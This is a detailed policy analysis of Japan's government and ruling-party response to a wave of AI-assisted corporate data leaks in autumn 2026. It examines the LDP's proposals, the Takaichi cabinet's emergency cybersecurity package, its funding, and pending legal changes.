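The technical evidence mostly supports them on the cause. JPCERT/CC described known flaws, files left accessible to outsiders, internal tools open to the internet and APIs that did not check permissions properly. System owners could have fixed nearly all of these without help from the police or the military. Companies could also have made the leaks smaller by deleting former members' records. Both JPCERT/CC and the NCO asked them to delete data they no longer needed.

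In some cases, though, the failure occurred outside the company whose customers suffered. Daiichi Kosho's possible leak came through a contractor, and JR East linked its own to the attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier. Customers of a cloud provider cannot install its patches, although they can choose the provider carefully and limit what they store there.

The stronger claim, that no state power would have prevented the leaks, goes too far. Officers would usually have been too late to use access and neutralization. But if the failures were basic and widespread, compulsory minimum standards and advance inspections for companies holding millions of records might have prevented more leaks than any power to disable servers. The standards would also have been expensive, and some companies would have met them only on paper. The 2025 law did not impose such standards on these companies. The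 Personal Information Protection Commission could act against poor protection of personal data, but on October 7 it issued an alert.

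## October 9 to 23: the ruling party's proposal

On October 9, as government agencies were publishing their alerts, officials briefed the LDP cyber headquarters about the leaks. The NCO told the lawmakers that it did not yet know whether the cases were related or whether the attackers had used AI, Akinai reports. It recommended much the same steps as its alert that day. The Personal Information Protection Commission and METI described what they were already doing to prevent leaks and help small businesses.

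Masaaki Taira, who chairs the headquarters, was much less cautious. He said that cybersecurity had entered a new phase, that Japan was now in an emergency, and that the public had to face it together with the government. He called the emergency *yuji*, a word Japanese politicians often use for war. The party published an account of the meeting on October 14 but announced no demands.

The lawmakers agreed on a proposal on October 20. Taira told them that he had met many anxious people in his constituency, and that the party was writing the proposal at short notice to reassure the public. The evidence had also changed since the first meeting, because on October 19 GMO's security company had published its report on ARTEX, the AI hacking tool it had found on a server that attackers used against Japanese companies.

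Taira took the text to Takaichi on October 23 with two colleagues from the headquarters, Keitaro Ohno and Takuo Komori. Written in eleven days, it is titled *サイバーセキュリティ対策の抜本的強化に関する提言*, roughly "Proposal for fundamentally strengthening cybersecurity", and makes requests of 11 ministries and agencies. Some requests concerned programs already under way, such as Project YATA-Shield, while others, such as a compulsory identity card, would affect most people in Japan.

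### The eve of a cyber emergency

The party called the situation the "eve of a cyber emergency". It wrote that the leaks went beyond poor management at individual companies and threatened the foundations of Japan's economic and national security, according to Akinai.

The wording is a little confusing. On October 9 Taira said the emergency was already here. The October 20 text puts it in the future, but also asks the government to act on the understanding that Japan faces a "cyber emergency". An interview with Taira by Kuramae and Ito, published on November 5, helps clarify the term by associating it with attacks that stop electricity or trains. By that standard Japan was not in a cyber emergency in October, because JR East had lost email addresses but still controlled its trains.

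It is harder to say whether Japan was on the eve of one. The autumn attackers mostly entered websites and apps, which companies usually run separately from the equipment that controls a power grid or a railway. There is little public evidence that they could have reached that equipment. State-backed groups such as Volt Typhoon are a better reason for the warning, since they have reportedly prepared to disable infrastructure in a war. The party had made that argument in May.

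The diagnosis is most convincing about ordinary companies. The party wrote that intruders were widely targeting companies with large amounts of personal data, including those that the law does not require to have advanced defenses. It considered raising their standards urgent. The leaks at Yakiniku King and BookOff fit this description well.

### AI saturation attacks

The party warned that Japan would soon face what it called an AI saturation attack. In military usage, a saturation attack fires more missiles at once than the defender can shoot down. The party used the term for an attack in which AI systems exploit vulnerabilities automatically and strike together in greater numbers than defenders can handle.

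A saturation attack would more likely overwhelm the people who have to read the alarms, work out which ones matter and repair each flaw, whereas a DDoS attack overwhelms a server with traffic. A heading in the interview by Kuramae and Ito similarly contrasts attacks in "AI time" with defense in "human time".

Taira, who was Japan's first cybersecurity minister until October 2025, bases his view partly on an earlier case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers apparently backed by the Chinese government had misused its programming tool Claude Code to attack several companies and government agencies. Taira stressed that the AI needed only an initial instruction and then decided what to do and carried out one attack after another. As minister, he had predicted that AI would one day fight AI.

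On October 20 the party still expected saturation attacks in the near future. By November 5 the interview with Taira had a heading, in quotation marks, stating that they had begun. The evidence supports part of this claim. GMO's analysts found seven servers that attackers had used with AI, mainly against Japanese companies, so the attacks clearly involved automation and some scale.

It is much less clear that the volume of attacks overwhelmed anyone. The attacker Cyber Security Cloud tracked sent about one request every two seconds, which an ordinary website can easily handle. Many victims seem to have lost data through old flaws and badly protected APIs, which more staff to read alarms would not have fixed. A shortage of specialists might appear first at the national level, since hundreds of small companies attacked in the same month would need help from the same few people.

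The party concluded that companies could no longer rely on stopping intruders at the edge of their networks or on reacting after the damage was done. It wanted companies to move to zero trust and Japan to build active defenses in normal times. Zero trust would have helped against some of the October methods, because an app server that checks permission at every request can refuse a user who suddenly asks for an administrator's privileges. But redesigning a company's systems this way takes money and skilled staff, and a small online shop would do better to install its patches first.

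### The Cyber Response Headquarters

The party's main demand was a Cyber Response Headquarters led from the prime minister's office, with the NCO as its secretariat. The headquarters would meet quickly after an attack caused serious damage and push every ministry to act. EconoTimes reports that one of the party's reasons was that responsibilities were divided among ministries.

Japan already had the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, in which the prime minister and all her ministers sit. The chief cabinet secretary and the cybersecurity minister are its deputy heads, according to the communications ministry's *第5節 サイバーセキュリティ政策の動向*. So the new headquarters would probably include many of the same people. The existing body adopts strategies, standards and budget priorities, as it did on July 31, whereas the new one would meet to manage the response to a particular attack.

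A meeting alone would not change much, because the prime minister can convene her ministers at any time. Takaichi did so three days after receiving the proposal. The party also asked for a stronger arrangement for the NCO to direct the first response to a serious incident across ministries, which could have had more effect.

This might help if, for example, attackers hit a cloud provider. Its customers could include a railway, a brokerage and hundreds of online shops, which answer to different ministries. If each ministry questions the companies it oversees and passes on the answers, the NCO may need days to notice that they all had the same supplier. An NCO with authority over the first response could tell the ministries on the first day what to ask and whom to warn.

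Even then, the government would need a new law before it could order ordinary companies to install patches, because authority over ministries does not extend to companies.

Akinai supports the idea in a comment at the end of his report. He argues that if each ministry looks after its own industries, the government will fall behind attackers who use AI to strike many companies at once. He also thinks that as attackers automate, defenders will need AI to find their own flaws before the attackers do.

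In *後手後手！* (roughly "Always a step behind!", 2026), the business magazine FACTA criticizes the people who would be in charge. It says the prime minister's office at first kept its distance and treated the leaks as crimes for investigators. When the Times Car leak became known, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara said on September 30 only that the government would watch the situation to ensure a proper response. According to the magazine, the office began to act in earnest only after criminals had traded through GMO customers' accounts, and by then it was too late.

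This criticism can support either side. If the office was slow because nobody had the job of noticing a pattern across industries, a permanent command body with its own staff should help. But if senior politicians did not think a car rental company's leak was important, a headquarters under the same politicians might not have met any sooner. The party wanted it to meet after "serious damage", but many of the autumn leaks were individually modest. A fixed trigger, such as a number of stolen records or affected companies, would leave less to the discretion of the prime minister's office.

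### Specialists

The NCO would need more skilled staff to direct a national response. The party said Japan lacked "top gun" specialists able to counter the most advanced attacks, and called this a national Achilles' heel. It wanted the government to match private-sector pay for these specialists, including "white-hat" hackers, who test systems with the owner's permission.

The party proposed a new personnel and pay system for this, making full use of what Japanese employers call job-type employment, in which they hire someone for a defined job and pay for that job. Japanese ministries more often recruit young generalists, move them between posts every few years and raise their pay gradually. That works badly for a 30-year-old specialist who could earn far more at a security company.

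The proposal makes sense, but it would have taken some time to help. Japan sets most civil service pay by law, and a ministry may hesitate to pay a new hacker more than the director who supervises them. Higher government pay could draw people away from the companies that were tracing the attackers' servers in October. It would increase Japan's total defenses only if it also persuaded more people to enter the field or return from abroad.

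The party also wanted some specialists in operational roles. It asked the government to strengthen the active cyber defense capabilities of the police and the Self-Defense Forces, and to expand the National Police Agency's special cyber investigation unit. It also asked the NCO to exchange more threat information with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and similar agencies in other friendly countries.

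### Contacts with AI companies

The party asked the NCO to set up direct lines to the main American AI developers, naming OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It did so because earlier in the year Japan had needed the US Treasury's help to get Mythos Preview, and Washington had then cut off access to Anthropic's newer models for a time.

A direct line to Anthropic might have given Japanese officials quicker answers about which models they could still use, though it could not have reversed the US order. It could also help in an investigation, because a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see that a customer is using it for attacks and close the account.

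The attacks on South Korean banks show the limits of this approach. ARTEX ran mainly on a Chinese model there, which none of the three American companies could have cut off. If attackers run an open model on their own machines, there may be no company that can cut off their access.

Taira seems to have thought the government had made progress by November. According to the headline of the third part of his interview with Kuramae and Ito, published on November 7, the government can now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happens. That is less than receiving the companies' information about flaws in advance, which Japan was still seeking that month.

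After the meeting with Takaichi, Taira told reporters that attackers were using AI to strike at low cost and that he wanted, as soon as possible, a system in which AI could defend by itself, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *自民黨示警「網路有事前夜」 日本將設緊急指揮中心* (2026). The party's written requests were more modest. It wanted the government to use AI to check its own systems and to continue Project YATA-Shield. Under both, people would still decide what to do about any flaws found.

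Autonomous defense would react much faster, but its mistakes could do harm. For example, a program that wrongly detects an intruder in a hospital's system might shut down the system that doctors need. The program's owners would have to decide in advance which actions it may take without human approval.

### More pressure on company managers

The party wrote that cybersecurity was a top concern for management and not only the IT department's responsibility. It wanted the government to encourage companies, especially listed ones, to prepare their organizations before an attack. Officials had already asked executives to do this in May and on October 9. The party's proposal added ways for investors and regulators to pressure executives.

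The party asked the Financial Services Agency and others to promote the inclusion of important cybersecurity information in the annual securities reports in which listed companies describe their business to investors. This would reach listed retailers and restaurant chains as well as banks, so it matches the party's diagnosis better than most of its other demands. Having to describe their companies' defenses publicly may at least lead boards to ask what those defenses are.

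Investors would learn almost nothing from the reports if companies wrote only that they take security seriously and have set up a committee. Companies have a good reason to leave out details, since attackers can read the reports too. But shareholders would find it useful to know how many people's data a company holds, how often it tests its systems and which executive is responsible, and this information wouldn't help an intruder much.

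The party also wanted the Personal Information Protection Commission to use its existing powers more firmly. It said the commission should not hesitate to demand reports, inspect premises, and issue recommendations or orders when a company was slow to report a large leak or played it down. This needed no new law, so it was one of the few demands the authorities could have acted on within days.

Companies often do not know at first how much data they have lost. An honest company may announce that 10,000 records were stolen and discover a month later that the intruder took a million. If the commission treats every low first estimate as an offense, lawyers will advise their clients to wait or to reveal as little as possible. JPCERT/CC was already short of technical details from victims. The commission would therefore need to distinguish companies that hid what they knew from those that were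 still finding out.

The party also demanded basic rules for each industry on the copies of identity documents that companies collect when they check who their customers are, including how long companies may keep them. The Times Car leak illustrates the problem, since a car rental company has to check that a driver has a valid licence but may not need a picture of it years later. If the company has already deleted the picture, an intruder cannot steal it, even with very capable AI. This proposal would probably have reduced the harm from the autumn leaks more directly than any of the party's other ideas.

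The party also noted that when a company has to contact its customers after a leak, criminals can send fake notices that look the same. It asked the NCO to work with the privacy commission and business groups on a safe way to notify people. Customers who had just received fraudulent emails containing details of their real hotel bookings would have had good reason to distrust a genuine warning.

To help smaller companies, the party asked METI to increase subsidies for the "cybersecurity helpers" service, which combines monitoring, emergency help and insurance at a low price. Akinai reports that, by the party's count, the service had been used in about 10,900 cases by March 2026, through 47 providers. Japan has more than three million small and medium-sized businesses, so the service would have to grow enormously to make much difference nationally.

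### A compulsory identity card

The party asked the Digital Agency to consider requiring everyone to get a My Number card. Every resident of Japan has a My Number, a 12-digit number that the state uses for tax and social security, but the card is optional. It contains a chip that a card reader or phone can check.

Criminals can use stolen pictures of documents, such as the licences leaked from Times Car, to impersonate people. On October 9 the Financial Services Agency reminded financial companies that online identity checks must also cover features such as the document's thickness and the customer's face, so that a flat copy does not pass. An electronic check of the chip is harder to fool because a photograph of the card does not contain the chip's data.

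Making the card compulsory would not by itself stop this kind of fraud. A bank that accepted pictures of licences could still be deceived, even if every customer had a My Number card. The government would have to persuade or require businesses to use the chip. It could do that without forcing anyone to get a card, for instance by having businesses ask for another document with a chip. The card also would not keep intruders out of a company's customer database.

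Akinai raises a political objection to a compulsory card. He writes that it would directly affect each person's rights and obligations, and that the government would have to explain exactly what it wanted to require before the public would accept it. He makes the same point about another request, which the party left out of its own announcement, for a study of using domestic communications data.

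The party had anticipated part of this objection. It asked only for a study, and wanted the government meanwhile to offer more services through the card, put it on smartphones and help people unused to digital technology. These steps would make a compulsory card more useful and easier to get, but they leave open the more basic question of whether the state should compel people to have one because companies failed to protect their data. The case for the card would be stronger with figures on how much fraud the chip would prevent.

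### The first answers

Takaichi told Taira's group that the attacks were becoming more serious and more numerous, and acknowledged that the public was increasingly anxious. Newtalk, relying partly on the Sankei newspaper, reports that she promised to build the necessary arrangements under her office's leadership and to speed up the ministries' work. She also said the government would work together to put access and neutralization into practice.

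Her wording was close to the party's, but she did not promise to create the Cyber Response Headquarters. The prime minister's office recorded only that she had received the proposal. Newtalk therefore overstated the outcome when it announced in its headline that Japan would set up an emergency command center. Its article also presented several of the party's demands as the government's own.

Communications minister Fujii gave a more detailed answer the same day. According to Akinai, he called all five requests to his ministry extremely important and responded to each.

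| The party's request | Fujii's answer |
|---|---|
| Stronger security at telecom companies | A new expert group will discuss measures and rules |
| More research by NICT and others | The ministry will seek money in the fiscal 2027 budget |
| Stopping attackers from using other people's devices as relays | A second expert group will discuss measures |
| Better security at local governments, with state support | The ministry will again ask them to fix basic flaws, and will help them look for flaws with AI |
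| Faster introduction of quantum encryption | The ministry will seek money for a test network linking Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka |

Fujii mostly described work that had started before the party's proposal. His ministry announced the first expert group on October 16, after a large data leak at a telecom company, and the group first met on October 22. It is studying data protection and security in telecoms as advanced AI arrives and carriers run more of their services through software and the cloud. Its members will discuss regulation as well as technical measures, so it could lead to binding rules, but it will not finish until around summer 2027.

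The second group, which studies how telecom companies and others should respond to more sophisticated attacks, has an earlier deadline, the end of 2026. It first met on May 29 and had held four closed meetings by July. On October 2 the ministry published its recommendations on residential proxies. These services send traffic through devices in people's homes, such as internet-connected cameras, so that an attacker's requests seem to come from an ordinary household.

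This work is relevant to the autumn attacks because the attacker whom Cyber Security Cloud tracked kept changing IP addresses. The company's report does not establish that the addresses belonged to home devices, but a residential proxy service would allow such rapid switching. If telecom companies can find and clean up home devices used as proxies, attackers will have fewer addresses to use.

Quantum encryption fits the attacks much less closely. The party wanted a network for quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as light signals that an eavesdropper cannot read without disturbing them. The network would supplement post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical methods designed to resist quantum computers. The usual argument for acting early is that a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

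That may be a good reason to protect diplomatic or military communications, but it has little to do with the customer records that attackers took in October. The attackers entered the systems where companies kept the data, so they did not need to break the encryption that protects data in transit. The ministry requested 28.8 billion yen (about $180 million) for quantum communications in 2027, up from 2.2 billion yen in the initial 2026 budget. More than half, 15 billion yen, was for demonstrating the wide-area network.

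The request about local governments was more urgent. The party wanted them to list all their web systems, including those run by contractors, and to consider suspending a service until its flaws had been dealt with. Late on October 21, two days before Fujii spoke, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, released an update for a serious vulnerability. The NCO and other agencies urged organizations to install it, and Fujii's ministry notified local governments and the critical infrastructure operators in telecoms, broadcasting and the post. Before installing the update, a town without a complete list would have had to find out which of its websites used PHP.

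## October 26 to early December: the emergency package

Prime Minister Takaichi convened a new ministerial meeting on cybersecurity on October 26, three days after Masaaki Taira brought her the LDP's proposal. She gave her ministers until about the end of the following week to write an emergency package and work out how to pay for it.

Besides ordering more support for small businesses and better collection of information from victims, she gave several instructions that addressed weaknesses of the October response, according to the Prime Minister's Office:

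- Industry minister Akazawa was to bring forward simulated attacks, in which highly skilled testers use advanced AI to look for weak points. He was also to speed up a network for observing attacks along whole supply chains, so that small suppliers could react quickly too.
- Cybersecurity minister Furukawa was to get more security companies to join the public-private council, and to find ways of spreading Akazawa's projects more widely.
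- The NCO was to write separate material for executives, specialists and the public. With METI's help, it was also to build a system through which victims could use private experts from the first response through to recovery.

The separate material was a sensible change, because on October 9 the NCO had sent everyone the same list of about 50 measures.

Takaichi also said that once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would choose strategically among all its options, including access and neutralization.

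The ministers could finish the package in under two weeks partly because they were collecting projects that officials had already planned. For example, Akazawa had told reporters on October 23 that IPA, the technical agency under his ministry, would set up a team of white-hat hackers in November, according to the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ AIで模擬攻撃し弱点探す* (2026).

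At an October 29 meeting of the government's economic council, private-sector members called for stronger cybersecurity, planned on the assumption that AI attacks will happen. Takaichi asked Furukawa at the same meeting to give the public timely information, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The NCO opened its special website on the attacks the next day.

The ministers met again on November 6 and adopted the package. The Cabinet Secretariat's agenda lists it as the only item and gives the meeting time as 5:15 to 5:45 p.m. That is too short to debate dozens of measures, so the ministries had evidently agreed on them beforehand. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara had coordinated the drafting, and Jiji Press' *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026) had outlined the package the day before.

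### Whether the meeting is the command body the LDP wanted

The ministerial meeting did part of the job the LDP had in mind for its Cyber Response Headquarters. Takaichi led it from her office, gave individual ministers orders with a deadline, and called them back eleven days later to approve the result.

But both sessions were about policy, whereas the LDP wanted a body to manage the response to a particular attack. In her published remarks, Takaichi did not say what kind of attack would bring the ministers together again, and she did not give the NCO authority over other ministries in an emergency.

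The part of the package closest to the party's idea is a joint response team, which the government will send to organizations facing serious attacks. Its members will come from the NCO, other ministries, the police, the Defense Ministry and the Self-Defense Forces. The team could decide on site who does what, but it would be less useful when one attack on a cloud provider affects hundreds of organizations in different places.

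So the government adopted the meeting and put off the decision on a headquarters.

### What the ministers adopted

The package has four pillars: basic measures that also use AI, information gathering and investigation, strategic responses to attacks, and help for victims. The web engineer Jxck goes through the Cabinet Secretariat's text in a November 19 blog post, *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026).

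| Measure | Who acts | For whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" team for simulated attacks | IPA, under METI | Companies, largely through the security firms that serve them | End of November 2026 |
| Cyber rescue team | Public and private specialists | Organizations that need help in the first stage of an attack | Secretariat by March 31, 2027 |
| Wider "cybersecurity helpers" service | METI | Small and medium-sized businesses | No date; Takaichi asked for quick work on it |
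| AI checks of government systems | Each ministry, with Furukawa in the lead | The government itself | Earlier than planned |
| Revised guidelines on protecting personal data | Personal Information Protection Commission | Businesses that handle personal data | January 2027, as a target |

### Basic measures

Jxck points out that the first pillar's title refers to basic measures that "also" use AI. He reads it as a request that everyone finally carry out ordinary security measures properly. The evidence from October supports that emphasis. On November 5, the day before the ministers met, the NCO issued another alert, this time to businesses that run websites and mobile apps. It listed poor security in app development among the causes of the recent leaks, according to the technology site Sumahon's *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026).

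The best-known measure is the "top gun" team at IPA, which will run penetration tests to find weaknesses in Japanese systems. It will leave attackers' servers to the police and the military. Akazawa said on October 27 that he did not have active cyber defense in mind. ABC News wrote that the team would use AI to counter hackers, which readers could mistake for fighting attackers directly.

A thorough test of one company can occupy several skilled people for weeks, so a single team could test only a tiny fraction of Japan's companies. The government seems to have recognized this. According to the passage Jxck quotes, the team will also train testers at private security firms, give those firms a place to try AI-assisted testing, and develop tools for them. If most companies benefit at all, it will probably be through these firms. IPA must also check that the team's members are trustworthy,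 since people who test a system learn how to break into it.

The communications ministry is in charge of separate help for local governments, and specialist companies will join a support team that helps towns use AI models to look for flaws, according to ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026), a report from the Sankei newspaper. Jxck complains mildly about the division of work between ministries, but adds that one ministry could not have managed it all.

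The central government will check its own important systems with advanced AI, using advice from the AI Safety Institute. Jxck suspects that officials brought in the institute to answer the objection that an AI with access to a ministry's system might damage it. He also wonders whether the top gun team will do some of these checks, which the text leaves unclear.

The privacy commission's guidelines could be the most useful part of the first pillar. The commission aims to revise its guidance on how businesses must keep personal data safe, and the package calls on companies to delete data they don't need. Jxck connects this with a trend of Japanese companies no longer holding personal data, including some that have not had a leak. He expects more of them to check the My Number card's chip electronically instead of using pictures of identity documents.

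Unlike the October alerts, the guidelines explain duties that companies already have under the data protection act. After a leak, a company that had kept ten-year-old licence scans against clear guidance would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. This effect depends on how precise the commission is. If the guidelines only tell companies to delete what they do not need, a marketing department could decide that it needs everything. A fixed retention period for each type of document would prevent that.

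### Information and the joint investigation

Under the second pillar, the NCO will try to bring security vendors and cloud companies into the public-private council. These companies see attacks on many customers at once, so they can spot patterns that no single victim would notice. But a vendor can decline to join, and may hesitate to share information that it sells to its clients.

IPA and NICT will work together on analysis. On November 6 the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint police investigation under Article 61-3 of the Police Act. The order covers large leaks of personal data that came to light on or after January 1, 2026, and in which intruders used advanced techniques against companies and other organizations.

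Prefectural forces do most police work in Japan, so a restaurant chain in one prefecture and a retailer in another would normally report to different forces, even if both were attacked from the same server. Under the order, all the prefectural forces work with the Kanto Regional Police Bureau, a branch of the national agency. The joint headquarters is in the bureau's special cyber investigation department.

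The Tokyo police's cybercrime division has a separate headquarters for investigating the attack on GMO Internet. This makes sense because that case also involves extortion and trades in customers' accounts. But the two teams will have to share their findings if the same tools or servers appear in both cases.

The order came almost six weeks after the Times Car leak drew the government's attention at the end of September, and 18 days after GMO's analysts concluded that one group had probably caused several of the leaks. An earlier start might have helped, since attackers can delete servers within hours and companies often keep logs for only a few months. Investigators can still find connections in the evidence the prefectural forces have already collected.

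### Teams for different stages of an attack

The third pillar commits the government to using active cyber defense where it can, and creates several teams with similar names, most of them provisional. Following an imaginary company through an attack makes them easier to tell apart.

Suppose analysts learn that a skilled group is targeting hotel booking systems. An "outreach team", due in November, would contact hotels at risk and advise them before a break-in. If intruders got into one chain's systems, the public-private rescue team could help its staff contain the damage. Police from a "fast forensic force" would secure the logs and other evidence before someone wiped the machines to get the business running again. The joint response team would come only if the attack threatened national security or had serious effects on society or the economy.

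A small inn would more likely use the "cybersecurity helpers" service, which METI will expand to include help with recovery and backups. A backup that the intruder cannot reach is the best remedy for ransomware because the victim can restore its files without paying, but it does not protect customer records that the intruder has already copied.

The government also promises to give businesses tools and manuals for threat hunting, and to build closer personal contacts with investigators in friendly countries.

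The forensic force addresses a conflict between restoring service and preserving evidence. A company under attack wants to restore its service as fast as possible, and the quickest way is often to reinstall the server, which destroys the traces investigators need. If the police can copy the data within hours, the company can preserve the evidence and still restore its service quickly.

The government promised only to set up the rescue team's secretariat by the end of the fiscal year, on March 31, 2027, nearly five months after ministers adopted the emergency package. Companies attacked during the winter might still have to rely on the police, IPA or a private firm.

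### Help for victims

The fourth pillar mostly covers where companies and individuals can get help. Companies can contact the police, IPA, free business advice centers called *yorozu* support bases, or a desk at the ministry for their industry. Individuals can start with their local government's consumer affairs center, which can direct them to a more specialized desk.

Jxck thinks these desks may be the most important part of the package, because they give small web businesses somewhere to turn. Many would notice an attack but not know what to do next. He has a point, although the desks' usefulness depends on their staff. A consumer adviser can tell someone whose licence leaked to watch for loans taken out in their name, but cannot recover the leaked image.

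The ministers also decided on a quick review of how telecom companies could restrict access to harmful sites. ITmedia NEWS reports that the government has site blocking in mind. To limit further misuse of stolen personal data, for example, a carrier would refuse to connect its customers to a site where criminals offered it.

To block a site, a carrier has to check where each customer is trying to go, which again raises the constitutional problem of the secrecy of communications. Blocking might keep curious people away from a public page of stolen records, but professional criminals, who are the most likely to commit fraud with the data, can use a VPN, move the page or trade the files privately. The government would therefore need to show that blocking prevents enough harm to justify inspecting everyone's requests.

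### The money

On the morning of November 6, before the ministers met, the cabinet released 9.96 billion yen from the year's reserve funds. Takaichi described this as the sum needed immediately, although news reports often treat it as the cost of the whole package. She told Finance Minister Katayama and the other ministers to keep working on funding for the rest.

Three bodies share the roughly 10 billion yen in reserve funds, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円 デジタル庁分の9割は不正アクセスを受けたGSS向け* (2026), which draws on their written requests. The National Police Agency gets 4.12 billion yen (about $26 million), mainly for equipment. The Digital Agency gets 3.80 billion yen to secure its systems, and the Cabinet Secretariat gets 2.04 billion yen for AI-aided checks of important government systems. Jxck gives the same split in rounded figures, citing the Finance Ministry's record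 of Katayama's press conference that day.

None of these items pays directly for better security at a restaurant chain, an online shop or a car rental company. The police equipment should help investigators working on those companies' cases, but nearly 60 percent of the money goes to protecting the state's own computers.

The government had reason to worry about its own systems. Of the Digital Agency's share, 3.45 billion yen is for Government Solution Service (GSS), a shared network and set of office systems for the ministries. On June 25 the agency noticed that someone was opening large numbers of GSS files through a maintenance worker's account. On July 9 it found that an intruder had got in through a flaw in a VPN device, and it shut down the account and blocked outside connections to the device. Data on about 246,000 people and businesses, mostly officials, may have leaked. The agency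 announced this on September 11 and said that no data on the general public was included.

The flaw was already public when the attackers used it, and it had initially been rated only "medium" in severity. The agency said it had started the repair faster than usual, but the attackers exploited the flaw before the patch was installed. The attack came about a month after nine government bodies told infrastructure operators to speed up their patching, and it shows how hard that advice is to follow, even for an organization with specialist staff.

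GSS will also become a more attractive target as it grows. The government plans to have about 280,000 people at 6,000 sites using it by March 2032. In July the cabinet had already decided to plan and introduce defenses against AI-driven attacks on GSS during fiscal 2026. The Digital Agency's request does not mention that plan or the summer intrusion, so it is unclear whether the reserve money pays for new protection or for work the agency had to do anyway.

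The rest of the agency's share goes to the system that puts My Number cards on smartphones (278 million yen), an authentication app and a government payment system.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that taxpayers cannot judge whether the amounts are reasonable, because the Digital Agency's request lists only four systems and four sums. It asks the government to publish at least the amount for each type of defense and the date the work will be finished. In September, Furukawa's predecessor, Hisashi Matsumoto, had given the usual official reason for secrecy, saying that details of a security response could well help attackers. A completion date is much less likely to help them than the product name of a new firewall.

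While the Diet is in session, as it was in November, the cabinet can use reserve funds only for certain purposes. All three bodies claimed the exception for urgent spending, but did not explain in their requests why the spending was urgent. The constitution requires the cabinet to seek the Diet's approval afterward, so lawmakers will be able to ask about the urgency then.

The sum was about 1.4 percent of what remained in the reserve that morning, and roughly a third of what the communications ministry wants for quantum communications in 2027.

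### The party's demands and the government's decisions

| LDP demand of October 23 | Government decision |
|---|---|
| Cyber Response Headquarters under the prime minister's office | Ministerial meetings and a joint response team; no headquarters in Takaichi's instructions |
| "Top gun" specialists at private-sector pay | A team at IPA; the passage that creates it covers vetting and training, but not pay |
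| Stronger cyber capabilities for the police and the military | 4.12 billion yen for the police and a commitment to use access and neutralization |
| AI checks of government systems | 2.04 billion yen and an earlier start |
| Direct lines to American AI developers | The top gun team will cooperate with AI developers in friendly countries |
| Firmer action by the privacy commission and rules on copies of identity documents | Revised guidelines, with a target of January 2027 |
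| More support for small businesses | Recovery and backup help from the "cybersecurity helpers" |
| Better cybersecurity disclosure by listed companies | Not in Takaichi's instructions |
| Compulsory My Number card | Not in Takaichi's instructions; money to secure the smartphone version |
| Study of domestic communications data | A study of how the NCO could detect suspicious traffic to companies |

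The government moved fastest where an existing agency could do the work with a little more money. It moved more slowly on the demands that would change how ministries hire or who gives them orders, and on the one that would impose a new duty on every resident. Takaichi also ordered studies of amendments to the 2025 law, same-day reporting of attacks and rules on supply-chain risk, none of which could take effect quickly.

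As with Project YATA-Shield in May, lawmakers and officials were probably working on the same ideas at the same time, so the overlap does not prove that the government was following the party's proposal. Akazawa's ministry had been briefing the party's cyber headquarters since October 9, and he announced the hacker team on the same day that Taira delivered the proposal.

### Staffing and voluntary action

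Jxck's assessment is mostly favorable. He writes that the officials behind the package only did coordination, but that no amount of money would have worked without it. He also credits them with trying to keep the teams from getting in each other's way. His main reservation is that nobody outside the government can tell who will be in the teams, what skills they will have or how far their help will go.

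Shortly after the LDP told it that Japan lacked top specialists, the government created at least five groups that need them, in addition to the police investigation and the AI checks. Private experts who join the rescue team will presumably have to leave other clients waiting, and a wave of attacks like October's would keep every group busy in the same week. Training more testers through IPA should eventually ease the shortage, but is unlikely to do so by winter.

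The other weakness is that ordinary companies can ignore most of what the government offers, because only the privacy guidelines, among the measures for them, have much legal force. They can decline a test, stay out of the council and never call the helpers. The businesses most likely to accept already take security seriously, while a company that left a known flaw open for a year may not read the NCO's website. The outreach team could help a little by approaching companies itself.

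Kihara called the package a "starting point" for a society with one of the world's highest levels of cyber resilience. On funding, Katayama promised to work closely with other ministries to put all the necessary security measures in place, as News On Japan's *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding* (2026) reports. Neither remark addresses what happens to companies that do nothing.

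### After the package

Both the top gun team and the outreach team had to be ready by the end of November. When Jxck wrote on November 19, he still could not say how the new teams would work in practice. The joint police investigation continued into December.

More money was not certain. Takaichi ordered a second supplementary budget on November 24, and Katayama said three days later that it would cover only disaster response and spending that later events had made truly necessary, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *片山財務相、2次補正は「災害対応など真に必要なもの」に限定 防衛費は「規模ありきではない」* (2026). Cybersecurity spending might fall in the second category, but ministries would have to argue for it. Takaichi had also told her economic council in October that she wanted to rely mainly on the regular annual budget instead of supplementary ones.

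Most of the long-term funding would therefore probably have to come from the budget for fiscal 2027, which starts in April. Japanese cabinets usually approve the draft budget in late December. Ministries had submitted their requests by the end of August, before most of the autumn leaks became public. The Digital Agency, for instance, had asked for 240 million yen for its own audits, training, drills and vulnerability checks, up from 130 million yen in 2026.

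## Proposals to change the law

On November 6, when the ministers adopted the emergency package, Prime Minister Takaichi also ordered work on four matters that may lead to new rules. She asked cybersecurity minister Furukawa to study amending the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act so that the government could gather more information about attacks on Japan. She also told him to make core infrastructure operators' reports reach the NCO much faster, and to study how the NCO could detect suspicious traffic to private companies. She told the National Security Secretariat, which staffs the National Security Council, to lead work on supply-chain risk. The remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office contain no deadline for any of this work.

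Takaichi did not mention the LDP's most sensitive request, which was to consider using data about communications inside Japan. Four days later, reporters' first question to Furukawa was about that request.

### Reports within hours

Core operators must currently report an attack "promptly", which usually means within three to five days. Takaichi wants the NCO to learn of an attack within a few hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest.

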